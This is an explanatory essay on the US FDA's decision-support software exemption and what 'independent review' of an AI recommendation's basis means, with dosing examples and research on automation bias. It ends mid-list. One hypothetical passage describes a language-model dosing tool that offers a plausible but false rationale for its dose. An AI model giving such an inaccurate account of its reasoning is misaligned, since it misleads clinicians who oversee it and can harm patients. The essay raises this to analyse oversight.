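# Independent review of the basis of an AI recommendation as a requirement for human oversight

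## The US exemption for decision-support software

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. Much of it is routine, such as warnings that two drugs interact, reminders that a patient is due for breast cancer screening, and lists of the usual orders for an adult with pneumonia. Other products estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or rank the chemotherapy drugs for a particular tumour. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices, depending partly on whether the professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Congress wrote that test in 2016, and the FDA has since published four different interpretations of it.

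### What device status means for a developer

In US law, a device is roughly any instrument that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify on its own, without hardware, as Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) explained in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, a comparison of American, European and Canadian rules. The FDA infers intended use from labelling, advertising, other statements by the manufacturer, and the circumstances in which the manufacturer knows people are using the product. A spreadsheet does not become a device because a cardiologist does sums in it, but software that does the same arithmetic may well be a device if it is sold as a heart-attack risk calculator.

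Federal law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, "general controls" give enough assurance that devices in the lowest class are safe and effective. Among other things, these controls require manufacturers to register with the FDA, keep records, and report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Riskier devices usually also face review before sale. Under premarket notification, known as 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Premarket approval is far more demanding and requires the manufacturer to show with its own evidence that the product is safe and effective.

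Haynes Boone's client alert *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that a developer whose software falls outside the definition of a medical device is exempt from the device requirements both before and after sale. The FDA does not review the validation study before the software is first used on a patient, and no device rule requires the developer to tell the agency when a recommendation has harmed someone. The developer does not have to apply for the exemption either. It decides for itself that its product meets the conditions and starts selling. The FDA can disagree afterwards, when the software is already in use.

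### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under paragraph (1)(E), which covers decision support, a software function must meet four conditions to be exempt, all about what the software is for. The examples below come from the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

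1. The software must not be meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as an electrocardiograph. A program that tells two kinds of stroke apart on a brain scan fails. A program that works from the radiologist's written report can pass.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as practice guidelines. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory counts. The stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and so fails.
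3. Its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, passes. An app that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient fails, because the user is the patient.
4. Its purpose must be to enable that professional to *independently review* the *basis* for its recommendations, so that it is not the *intent* that the professional *rely primarily* on any of them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. The FDA's example is software that lists treatment options for someone with end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's record matches the guidelines' criteria, and flags any expected data that the record lacks.

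Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return an exempt function to FDA control if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first give notice and allow a period for comment.

The FDA calls the last condition Criterion 4, though "independent-review criterion" describes it better. Its meaning depends mostly on the italicised words, none of which Congress defined. The basis of a recommendation could be the published guideline behind it, the patient data and logic that went into it, the evidence that the software performs well, or the computation that produced the answer. "Independently" does not specify what the professional has to be independent of, and "primarily" plainly allows some reliance without specifying how much. "Intent" may weaken the whole condition. *Clinical Decision Support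 and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* (Van Laere, Muylle and Cornu, 2021), citing the legal scholars Evans and Ossorio, noted that a manufacturer only has to intend its software to be transparent, and need not succeed.

While the bill was on its way to the Senate, Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* quoted a supporter named Thompson, who called the condition common sense. Thompson argued that if the physician has all the underlying information and "can double check the basis for any recommendation", the software is only supporting the physician's practice and the FDA has no business regulating it. On this view, the physician's check replaces the FDA's review, so the case for the exemption depends on how reliable that check is.

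### Opaque models and automation bias

Drug-interaction warnings show how quickly the check can become difficult. Older checkers, as Van Laere and colleagues described them, use fixed if-then rules to compare the patient's medicines with a database of known interactions. A pharmacist who doubts a warning can look up the pair of drugs. But these checkers warn far too often, so doctors tire of the alerts and override most of them. Developers therefore try to make the warnings more specific by using a statistical model or machine learning to account for the patient's laboratory values and other illnesses. The resulting warning may be better, but no reference book contains the answer for this patient, and Van Laere and colleagues doubted whether a professional could really review its basis.

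A model is opaque when its user cannot follow the path from inputs to output. One cause is complexity. A neural network may have millions of numerical weights, and even the people who built it may be unable to say why one patient scored higher than another. Another cause is secrecy. A score that adds up ten weighted items is simple arithmetic, but a doctor cannot follow it if the company keeps the weights secret. Publishing the weights would solve the problem for the simple score but would do almost nothing to make the neural network easier to follow.

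The other difficulty is automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It matters to the exemption because a professional may have everything needed to check a recommendation and still not check it. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the professional fails to act because no prompt appeared. For example, a doctor might prescribe a wrongly suggested dose, or miss a dangerous drug combination because the checker did not flag it. In the second case, there is no recommendation whose basis the doctor could review.

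### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law. It does not bind anyone, and a developer may satisfy the statute some other way, but in practice it is the best available indication of when the agency will object.

The FDA's first interpretation of the exemption, its December 2017 draft *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, was the strictest about whether users could check a recommendation. Software would qualify only if it clearly explained its purpose, intended user, inputs and the rationale for its recommendation. The intended user also had to be able to reach the same recommendation alone, without relying primarily on the software. The supporting sources had to be public, because a practitioner could not independently evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information. One of the FDA's examples was a ventilator rule that any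 intensive-care doctor can apply by hand: if the oxygen pressure in the patient's blood is between 50 and 60 millimetres of mercury, the software suggests raising the oxygen fraction by 0.1, unless it is already at the maximum.

This reading gave "independently" a definite meaning, but it also excluded from the exemption nearly every machine-learning product a developer would want to sell. A model that finds a pattern in 100,000 patient records is useful largely because no doctor could have reached its answer unaided, and the records are almost never public.

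In September 2019 the FDA replaced the draft with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), which no longer required professionals to be able to reproduce the software's recommendation, only to understand the developer's account of it. The developer was to describe in plain language the data behind the algorithm and the logic or rationale it uses to reach a recommendation, "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". Sources no longer had to be public, as long as the developer made them available to the user.

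Two examples in the 2019 draft show how the FDA then treated opaque models. The first was a machine-learning algorithm that helps doctors tell influenza from other illnesses, such as the common cold, and whose logic and inputs were not explained. The FDA considered it a device and intended to oversee it because the agency treated influenza as a serious condition. The agency noted that the same software would be exempt if its logic and inputs were explained and available to the professional. The second example was an equally unexplained algorithm that alerts doctors to possible cholesterol problems. The FDA considered this a device too, but proposed enforcement discretion, a regulator's announced choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply, because it classed the condition as non-serious. The draft therefore let developers market unexplained software for non-serious conditions, while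 fully exempting explained software even for critical ones.

An explanation of the influenza algorithm might not have let a doctor check it. The draft assumed that a machine-learning model's logic can be explained in plain language.

### The 2022 guidance

The final guidance, issued in September 2022, surprised the industry. The law firm Akin Gump's alert *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* noted that the guidance omitted the risk-based enforcement discretion of 2019 and significantly narrowed the exemption, so many products that had seemed to qualify no longer did.

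Most of the narrowing took place in the third condition, which covers recommendations to a professional. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA cited automation bias, arguing that a user who sees one specific answer is more likely to accept it as correct than a user who has to choose from a list. It concluded that software giving a single diagnosis or treatment directs the professional, whereas Congress had exempted only software that supports the professional. The FDA also treated risk scores as specific outputs, and it excluded support for urgent decisions under both the third and fourth conditions.

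This meant that a risk score failed the third condition even if its formula was in standard textbooks and a doctor could work it out on paper. A ranked list from a far more complicated program could still qualify if the developer described its methods, data and validation. The agency had a reasonable concern about how people behave, but it tied this concern to the format of the output. Regulators can easily see the format, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can check the basis for the output.

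In an October 2022 client alert, *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, King & Spalding accused the agency of adding conditions to the third factor that are not in the statute. Others, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, made similar complaints, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

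### What changed in January 2026

The FDA gave way on much of this in a revision issued on 6 January 2026. It presented the revision as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (quoted in Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*). It reissued the document with a small correction on 29 January.

The largest change concerns single recommendations. The FDA still holds that software giving one specific output or directive fails the third condition. But where only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software otherwise meets every condition, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion. Its examples include:

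- software that recommends a specific antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics;
- software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test;
- software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

Each has a similar version that the FDA would still regulate. The cardiovascular predictor, for example, loses its exemption if it forecasts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

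These products are still legally devices, and their developers depend on a stated intention that the agency can withdraw, much as it dropped in 2022 the enforcement discretion it had proposed for minor conditions in 2019. The examples also stretch the rule they illustrate, since a cardiovascular risk estimate is not an "option", let alone the only appropriate one. Somebody also has to decide when only one option is appropriate. In another example, software gives several possible diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the software makes that judgment itself, a doctor checking its answer also has to check why it left out the others.

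The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias. In 2022 it discussed the bias mainly under the third condition, as the reason to distrust single outputs. In 2026 the discussion appears under the independent-review criterion. The agency dropped the passage linking the bias to single outputs but kept the point that urgency makes the bias worse. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify for the exemption, now because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference to such decisions from the pages on the third and fourth conditions. The agency also relaxed what it asks developers to disclose about how an algorithm works. It previously asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" and now asks for a summary of the "general approach", which may or may not include the logic.

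The four conditions are unchanged, because Congress set them and the FDA cannot amend them. Software that analyses scans or advises patients directly is still outside the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm note, called the changes incremental. That fairly describes the text but understates the effect on the independent-review criterion. From 2022, the third condition excluded most software that gives a doctor a single answer, regardless of what the doctor could check. Much of that software can now reach the market without FDA review if it meets the other conditions, and of those, only the independent-review criterion addresses whether a doctor can question the answer.

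The FDA has never said that a model can be too complex to qualify. Its 2026 list of approaches that a developer might summarise for the user includes "AI/ML techniques", alongside expert panels and meta-analyses of clinical studies. In the agency's descriptions of software that fails the exemption's fourth condition, the problem is information that the developer left out. One such product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The product fails because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record, how the developer put together the training and validation data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Better documentation would supply the first two. But if the model is opaque, the developer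 may not know the key variables for a given patient either, and the doctor could hardly tell a list of plausible variables from a list of the right ones. This is a problem for the whole exemption, because the fourth condition may only distinguish well-documented software from the rest, rather than software that people can check from software that they cannot.

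## What counts as the basis of a recommendation

"Basis" has four main meanings, and whether good documentation is enough depends on which one the professional is supposed to review. A single prescription can show how they differ.

A doctor is about to prescribe apixaban, a blood thinner that helps prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a high level suggests they are working poorly. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. Under the US label, the dose is half that for anyone who meets at least two of three thresholds: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three, and the doctor's software recommends 2.5 mg twice a day.

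### Four meanings of "basis"

A doctor who asks what that recommendation rests on could be asking about any of these:

1. The *sources*, meaning the published material behind the recommendation. Here that is the drug's label and the clinical trials behind the label.
2. The *inputs and logic*, meaning the facts about the patient and the way the software applied a rule to them. The patient is over 80, under 60 kg and above 1.5 mg/dL, which makes three thresholds out of three.
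3. The *validation evidence*, meaning evidence that the software performs well. The developer might have run it on 5,000 old prescriptions, for instance, and found that it chose the same dose as a specialist pharmacist in 97% of them.
4. The *computation*, meaning whatever the software actually did to turn the inputs into an output.

The sources and the validation evidence concern patients in general and don't change from one patient to the next. The inputs and logic concern the particular patient, as does the computation, which the software runs afresh on each patient's data. Sources and validation evidence can give a doctor good reason to trust the software, but they are little help in catching a mistake. If the software is wrong for three patients in 100, the doctor cannot tell from the validation study whether this patient is one of them. At best, the study shows that the software does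 worse in some group to which the patient belongs.

In a simple dosing tool, the logic and the computation are the same thing, because the whole program is three comparisons and a count. In a model that has learned from data, they differ. The computation may be millions of multiplications, and any "logic" on the doctor's screen is a summary produced by a person or another program. That summary may not reflect what determined the output. A developer can disclose the sources, the inputs, a plausible logic and the validation evidence without revealing the computation.

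The statute does not settle which meaning Congress intended. It refers to a decision "regarding an individual patient", so it would be odd if the professional needed to review only material that is identical for every patient. But doctors have always treated individuals on general evidence, and they don't work out the apixaban thresholds again from the pharmacology before writing a prescription. A doctor who knows that a tool did well on similar patients, and who then considers what is unusual about this one, is arguably exercising judgment in the ordinary way. The FDA asks for some general and some patient-specific information.

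### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the independent-review criterion.

1. The developer should state what the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients. This is not a basis in any of the four senses, but it lets the doctor judge whether the sources and the validation evidence apply at all. The apixaban thresholds, for example, are for atrial fibrillation. They do not apply to a patient who takes the drug for a clot in the leg.
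2. The developer should identify the information that the software needs, and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. This covers part of the inputs and logic. The doctor learns that the software uses weight, though not which weight it used today or what it did with it.
3. The developer should describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. The description should summarise the general approach, describe the data, and report the results of clinical studies. A doctor should be able to judge from it whether the data represent the doctor's own patients, whether the developer kept development and validation data separate, and in which groups the software is untested or erratic. Most of this is validation evidence.
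4. The software's output should include relevant information about the individual patient, along with what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. This is the rest of the inputs, and perhaps some of the logic.

The FDA discusses sources in the paragraphs after the list, not as a separate item in it. It asks that users be able to identify and obtain the underlying material, such as a practice guideline with its date or version. In a footnote, it adds that software warning of drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, current source.

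The developer can put the material for the first three recommendations in the software or in its labelling. Only the fourth is specifically about the output. The developer could therefore write most of the material the FDA asks for before the software is used for any patient, and never change that material.

The FDA comes closest to asking for the reasoning in an individual case when it says that understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient" will help the professional, but it does not include this among its four recommendations. Its examples are matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, comparing the patient with a reference database, and ranking the options by a set scheme. A person can follow each of these step by step, but the FDA does not describe the equivalent for a neural network.

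The FDA guidance does not require developers to disclose the computation. For all software, including complex or proprietary software, the developer should provide "adequate background information about underlying sources in plain language", which it can do without revealing a formula. AI methods are acceptable in principle. When two FDA officials presented the guidance to the public in March 2026, their slides kept only one example from the agency's list of possible approaches, AI and machine learning (Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). A developer might write that its software averages the results of 500 decision trees, which it built from 40,000 hospital records and tested on another 10,000. That summarizes the general approach well but doesn't tell a doctor why the software proposed a particular dose for a particular patient.

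One sensible reason for stopping short of the computation is that a printout of a model's weights would be useless to almost any doctor. The FDA also warns against information overload, and wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and leave the detail for those who want it. But a developer can only do that if it knows which information mattered to the decision. This is easy to tell with the three thresholds, but with a large learned model perhaps nobody knows. The FDA suggests that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion, but it does not say which cases those are or what result would count as a pass.

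### The FDA's passing and failing examples

The FDA illustrates the criterion with three products that satisfy it and two that fail it while meeting the other three conditions.

The list of treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the requirement for independent review because it connects a published guideline to a particular patient. A kidney specialist can check the patient's laboratory result against the relevant criterion in the guideline. The FDA also expects the guideline to describe its development and the clinical studies behind it in enough detail for a doctor who doubts it to examine its basis. A doctor who can make these checks has little need to know how the code works, because the logic is in the guideline and the doctor can see whether the software has misapplied it.

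The chemotherapy tool works directly from clinical studies, which makes the criterion harder to meet. It searches a database of studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, analyses the reported outcomes, and ranks the approved drugs for that type of cancer. To satisfy the criterion, the developer discloses how it selected the studies and provides the full reports, each with a short note on the study's strength, with details such as the number of patients and whether the researchers randomised them. The oncologist also sees the basis of the ranking, the studies that most closely match the patient, and the warnings from the drug labels.

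The depression tool has nearly the same design. It also ranks authorised treatments by their reported outcomes in a database of studies, and its users know what it is for and what it takes from the medical record. But it fails because the doctor cannot get the full study reports, and because the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show other considerations such as label warnings. In terms of the four meanings, the tool lacks the sources and their connection to this patient. The developer could probably fix both by adding documents and links, without changing the ranking algorithm.

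With the missing reports, a psychiatrist might notice that the top-ranked drug did well mainly in people in their thirties, when the patient is 75. But this checks the evidence for only one drug, and the software's recommendation is a ranking. If the database contains 60 studies, the order depends on all of them, on how the software weighted a small randomised trial against a large study without randomisation, and on how it handled studies that measured different outcomes. A conscientious doctor may read the three closest matches, which is enough to judge whether the first drug is reasonable but not whether it belongs above the second. The FDA asks for "the basis of the prioritization", which could be anything from a complete scoring formula to a one-sentence statement that the software favours larger effects in similar patients.

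The mammogram tool's three failings, listed in the previous section, involve different meanings of "basis". The failure to disclose items from the record concerns the tool's inputs. The second failing concerns the validation evidence. The developer does not disclose whether the development and validation datasets were independent, or how the 100,000 cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. A doctor whose patients mostly have dense breasts therefore cannot judge whether the results would hold for them. The third failing is that the doctor has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

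That phrase has two readings, and the FDA does not say which it means. It could mean the variables that matter most across all patients, which the developer can estimate once and print in the manual. The manual might list breast density, family history and earlier biopsies, in that order. The phrase could also mean the variables that led the software to suggest an extra ultrasound for this woman. These can easily differ from the overall list, since family history may rank second across all patients but have no effect for one whose relatives are all healthy. A developer can satisfy the FDA with another general document under the first reading, but under the second it has to explain an individual output, which is much harder for an opaque model, and it may fail without knowing.

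The third product that passes is for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that makes walking difficult. It uses the patient's age and average daily step count to list possible follow-up, such as an office visit or a breathing test. In place of a guideline, the doctor gets a plain-language account of how the algorithm uses the two inputs, a comparison between this patient and similar people in the underlying database, and a note of any limitations, such as days with no step count. The doctor can see, for example, that the patient walks far less than similar people but left the phone at home for half the month. So published sources are apparently not required, as long as the inputs are few and their meaning is obvious.

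None of the products that pass is clearly a machine-learning model. The step-count tool might be one, since the FDA does not say how its developer built the algorithm, but with only two inputs it would be about as transparent as such a model can be. The mammogram tool is the only product in this group of examples that the FDA describes as trained on cases. Developers of larger models know that the agency accepts AI techniques and what a poorly documented product lacks, but they have no worked example of a large model that passes.

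### One apixaban dose, three designs

Suppose that three products each recommend a single apixaban dose for the 82-year-old patient. Each would depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. This case seems to fit that description when the label prescribes one dose. Whether the discretion applies then depends on whether the product meets the independent-review criterion.

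The first product shows its rule. The screen lists the patient's age, a weight of 58 kg with the date of weighing, yesterday's creatinine result, the three thresholds, and a link to the label. The doctor can confirm the dose in about a minute and can also check whether an error in the data would change it. If the weight is a year old and the patient now weighs 63 kg, the patient still meets two of the three thresholds and the dose stays the same. The same is true if the creatinine was high only because the patient was dehydrated. The correct dose would be 5 mg only if both problems were present. A doctor can work this out without knowing anything about software, and would also notice if the product had wrongly applied the rule to a patient with a clot in the leg.

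This product would have satisfied even the strict 2017 draft, which required that the user be able to reach the same recommendation alone. It saves time and applies a rule that people forget, but its weakness is that it contains nothing the doctor could not look up. The recommendation is easy to review largely because the doctor could have managed without it.

The second product is a language model, a system that generates text. It also recommends 2.5 mg. Its explanation is that the label calls for half the dose in patients aged 80 or over because ageing kidneys clear the drug more slowly. The dose is right, but the label contains no such rule, since age alone meets only one threshold. A doctor who half remembers the label would probably accept the explanation, because age is part of the actual rule and kidney function does tend to decline with age. The false rule does not harm this patient,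 but the next one is 84, weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, and so meets only one threshold and needs the full dose. The same explanation would support giving this patient half the dose, which provides less protection against a stroke.

A doctor who reviews only the explanation will miss the error, which they would catch by opening the label. The explanation is worse than none because it gives the doctor a reason to stop looking. Current language models would probably state this rule correctly most of the time, but a wrong account looks just like a right one.

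The developer of this product could still follow most of the FDA's recommendations. It could describe the intended use, list the inputs, summarise the approach as AI, report a validation study in which the doses were nearly always correct, and display the patient's age, weight and creatinine beside the answer. The recommendations suit an explanation that the developer writes once and can check before release. A language model writes a new explanation for each patient, which nobody at the company has read. None of the FDA's examples mentions a language model, so it is unclear how the agency would treat a product that has an accurate manual but gives a false explanation of an individual case. One remedy is for the product to quote the label word for word and use ordinary code for the three comparisons. That would work well, but the doctor would then be reviewing the same basis as in the first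 product, presented in a chat window.

The third product is a learned model that weighs 200 variables from the record, including earlier bleeds, other medicines and the trend in the patient's haemoglobin. It uses the outcomes of many past patients to estimate the risks of a stroke and of a serious bleed at each dose. Suppose it recommends 5 mg for this patient, contrary to the label. The recommendation may be right, because the thresholds are crude and a patient who is barely over each of them might well do better on the full dose, but it may also be wrong.

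The developer has documented everything, and the screen lists the ten variables that contributed most. The doctor can check whether each value is correct, which would expose a mistyped weight, but cannot judge whether a steady haemoglobin should have outweighed a creatinine of 1.7. There is no rule to look up, and no easy way to work out mentally what the model would have recommended if the creatinine had been 1.9. The doctor must therefore choose between following the label and trusting the model's record in validation. Following the label is an independent decision, but the model has not contributed to it. If the doctor instead follows the model because of its record, the doctor is relying on it, quite possibly with good reason, and it is hard to see what else "rely primarily" could mean. A later section discusses the case for allowing that kind of reliance, which rests on the validation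 evidence.

Such a model could lose the exemption before anyone asked whether a doctor can review it. The second condition requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of the patient information used. The FDA would still regulate a cardiovascular risk calculator that used genetic variants without established relevance, and Faruq and Deoras attribute this to the first two conditions, not the fourth. A model with 200 inputs may easily include some that predict well for reasons nobody has established, such as the time a blood test was ordered. Recommending a single dose could also breach the third condition. If that dose departs from the label, the developer can hardly argue that it is the only clinically appropriate option. The developer could satisfy the condition by showing the model's dose and the label's dose in order of preference, but the doctor would be no better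 able to question the ranking.

### The source-attributes rule and its removal

A separate federal rule requires some of this disclosure until 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health-record software. Like the FDA, it is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to HHS (2023), over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software.

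ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision support. It covers predictive tools, which it defines as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). This definition includes the model with 200 variables but not the apixaban product that applies three fixed thresholds. Developers did not have to include predictive tools in their certified software, but those that did had to give users a set of facts called source attributes. These resemble what AI developers call a model card, a short standard description of a model and its limits.

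A predictive tool has 31 source attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's removal. They include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. They also include uses that are out of scope, which a doctor may find more helpful than another statement of what the tool is for. Developers had to provide the attributes by 31 December 2024. They must describe them in plain language and make them available on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule separately requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

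Nearly all of this is validation evidence or background about the developer, and it overlaps heavily with what the FDA recommends about the algorithm and its data. The FDA only recommends this information, whereas ONC made it a condition of certification. The attributes do not concern the individual patient, so for the 200-variable apixaban model they would be the same whether the patient was 82 or 45.

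In December 2025, ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model-card requirements, according to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*).

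The final version came out on 26 October 2026. ONC dropped much of its proposal and removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the change to predictive tools. Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the risk-management requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January.

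ONC's explanation, as Nonalgorithmic summarised it, was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. Much of what the FDA recommends under the independent-review criterion is the same kind of general document, and in January 2026 it still treated such documents as a large part of what enables a professional to review a recommendation. If doctors seldom open them, software can follow most of the FDA's advice without giving any doctor a reason to question a recommendation. This does not show that doctors also ignore information about the patient in front of them, such as a missing laboratory value beside a suggested dose, but it suggests that review at the bedside must depend mostly on the patient-specific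 part of the FDA's advice.

A large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards were used by hospital committees that buy software and oversee its safety, rather than by doctors at the bedside. This seems right, at least for methodical buyers. Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, a committee has time to ask whether the developer tested a model on patients like the hospital's own, and can call in a statistician.

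From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract with the developer, as Nonalgorithmic advises. ONC's reference to the FDA will not help with many of the tools in these records, because they are exempt from device regulation. The FDA's disclosure advice is voluntary for those tools, and the agency does not check before sale whether the developer has followed it.

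## What makes a review independent

Even if a developer discloses everything the FDA asks for, the professional must still be able to review it *independently*, a term Congress did not define. Most obviously, it means independently of the software, but a reviewer can depend on the software in some ways but not others.

### Three senses of independence

- *Independent evidence.* The reviewer has information bearing on the decision that did not come from the software's output. A doctor who opens the drug label or examines the patient has some.
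- *Independent judgment.* The reviewer forms a view that the software's answer has not pulled towards itself. Psychologists call this pull anchoring. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up near that number.
- *Independent errors.* The reviewer is no more likely to be wrong in the cases that the software gets wrong than in any others.

A second opinion is valuable when its errors are independent of those in the first. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor working alone is wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.5% of cases. If the doctor is also wrong in every case the software gets wrong, both are wrong in 5%, and the doctor catches none of the software's errors.

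A reviewer can easily have one kind of independence without the others. For example, another 82-year-old who needs apixaban has a recorded weight of 58 kg and a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. That meets two of the three thresholds for a reduced dose, so the software recommends half the usual dose. A pharmacist who has not seen the recommendation works out the dose from the same record and gets the same answer. But the weight is a typing error for 68 kg, so the patient meets only one threshold and needs the full dose. The recommendation could not have anchored the pharmacist's judgment, but both answers are wrong because they rest on the same incorrect weight. Their agreement shows only that the pharmacist and the software can both apply the rule. Weighing the patient would have been more useful than having a second reader check the record.

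A reviewer can have independent evidence and still let the recommendation influence how they interpret it. For example, software suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient. The doctor examines the patient and finds a swollen calf, which points to a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. But the doctor already has pneumonia in mind and puts the swelling down to an old injury.

A reviewer who has separate evidence and decides first can still make the same errors as the AI. A model trained on past diagnoses of heart attack may have learned to miss the patients whom doctors usually missed, such as those without chest pain, and a doctor with conventional training may well miss them too.

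In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found coinciding errors by people and AI when they reanalysed ten datasets of decisions between two options, with over 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Anchoring cannot explain the second person's errors. If anything, these cases should have been easier than average for people, since the first person got them right. The same features of a case probably misled both the second person and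 the AI.

People who saw the AI's advice after forming their own view were better at rejecting bad advice. When they disagreed with a wrong AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But this comparison overstates their advantage, because they had by definition already found the right answer and only had to keep it. They also resisted good advice, and when the AI was right they followed it only 34% of the time. The tie-break procedure was more accurate overall in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

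### What each sense requires

Independent evidence is the sense of independence that best fits the statute. The professional reviews the basis of a recommendation, so the recommendation already exists and is normally on the screen. The FDA wants professionals to rely on "their own judgment", but it does not ask for measures to prevent anchoring, such as hiding the software's answer until the doctor has entered their own. Even its strict 2017 draft required only that the user be able to reach the recommendation alone, not that they do so.

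Anchoring does less damage when a check has a definite answer than when the doctor has to weigh evidence, as with the swollen calf or the model with 200 variables. An anchored doctor who compares a patient's age, weight and creatinine with three thresholds will still notice if the software has misapplied the rule.

What a reviewer needs depends on the kind of independence:

| | Independent evidence | Independent judgment | Independent errors |
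|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knows which facts would settle the question | Could make the decision unaided | Knows where the software tends to fail |
| Access | The patient, the full record and the published sources | The case before the recommendation appears | Data or methods that the software did not use |
| Time | Enough to look things up or examine the patient | Enough to decide the whole case | Enough for another test or another person's opinion |
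| Authority | Can order tests and correct the record | Can enter a different answer | Can set the recommendation aside and call in a colleague |

Health professionals vary widely in competence because the FDA's definition covers anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including dentists, respiratory therapists, clinical social workers and technologists. A cardiologist can question a list of treatments for atrial fibrillation that would mean little to a social worker. At an FDA webinar in October 2022, Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's digital health centre, said the FDA's interpretation of the independent-review criterion can differ somewhat for software meant for specialists. The same software, with the same documentation, might therefore meet the criterion for one group of users but not for another.

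In its examples for this criterion, the FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" but does not mention authority. Suppose a nurse notices a wrong dose, but only a doctor can change the order, and the doctor is in surgery. The patient still gets the wrong dose, even though the review found the error. A hospital can weaken authority less obviously by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written reason to reject it.

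### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who catches mistakes will also make some, by rejecting recommendations that were right. Whether the review helps overall depends on three quantities:

- e, the error share, is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong.
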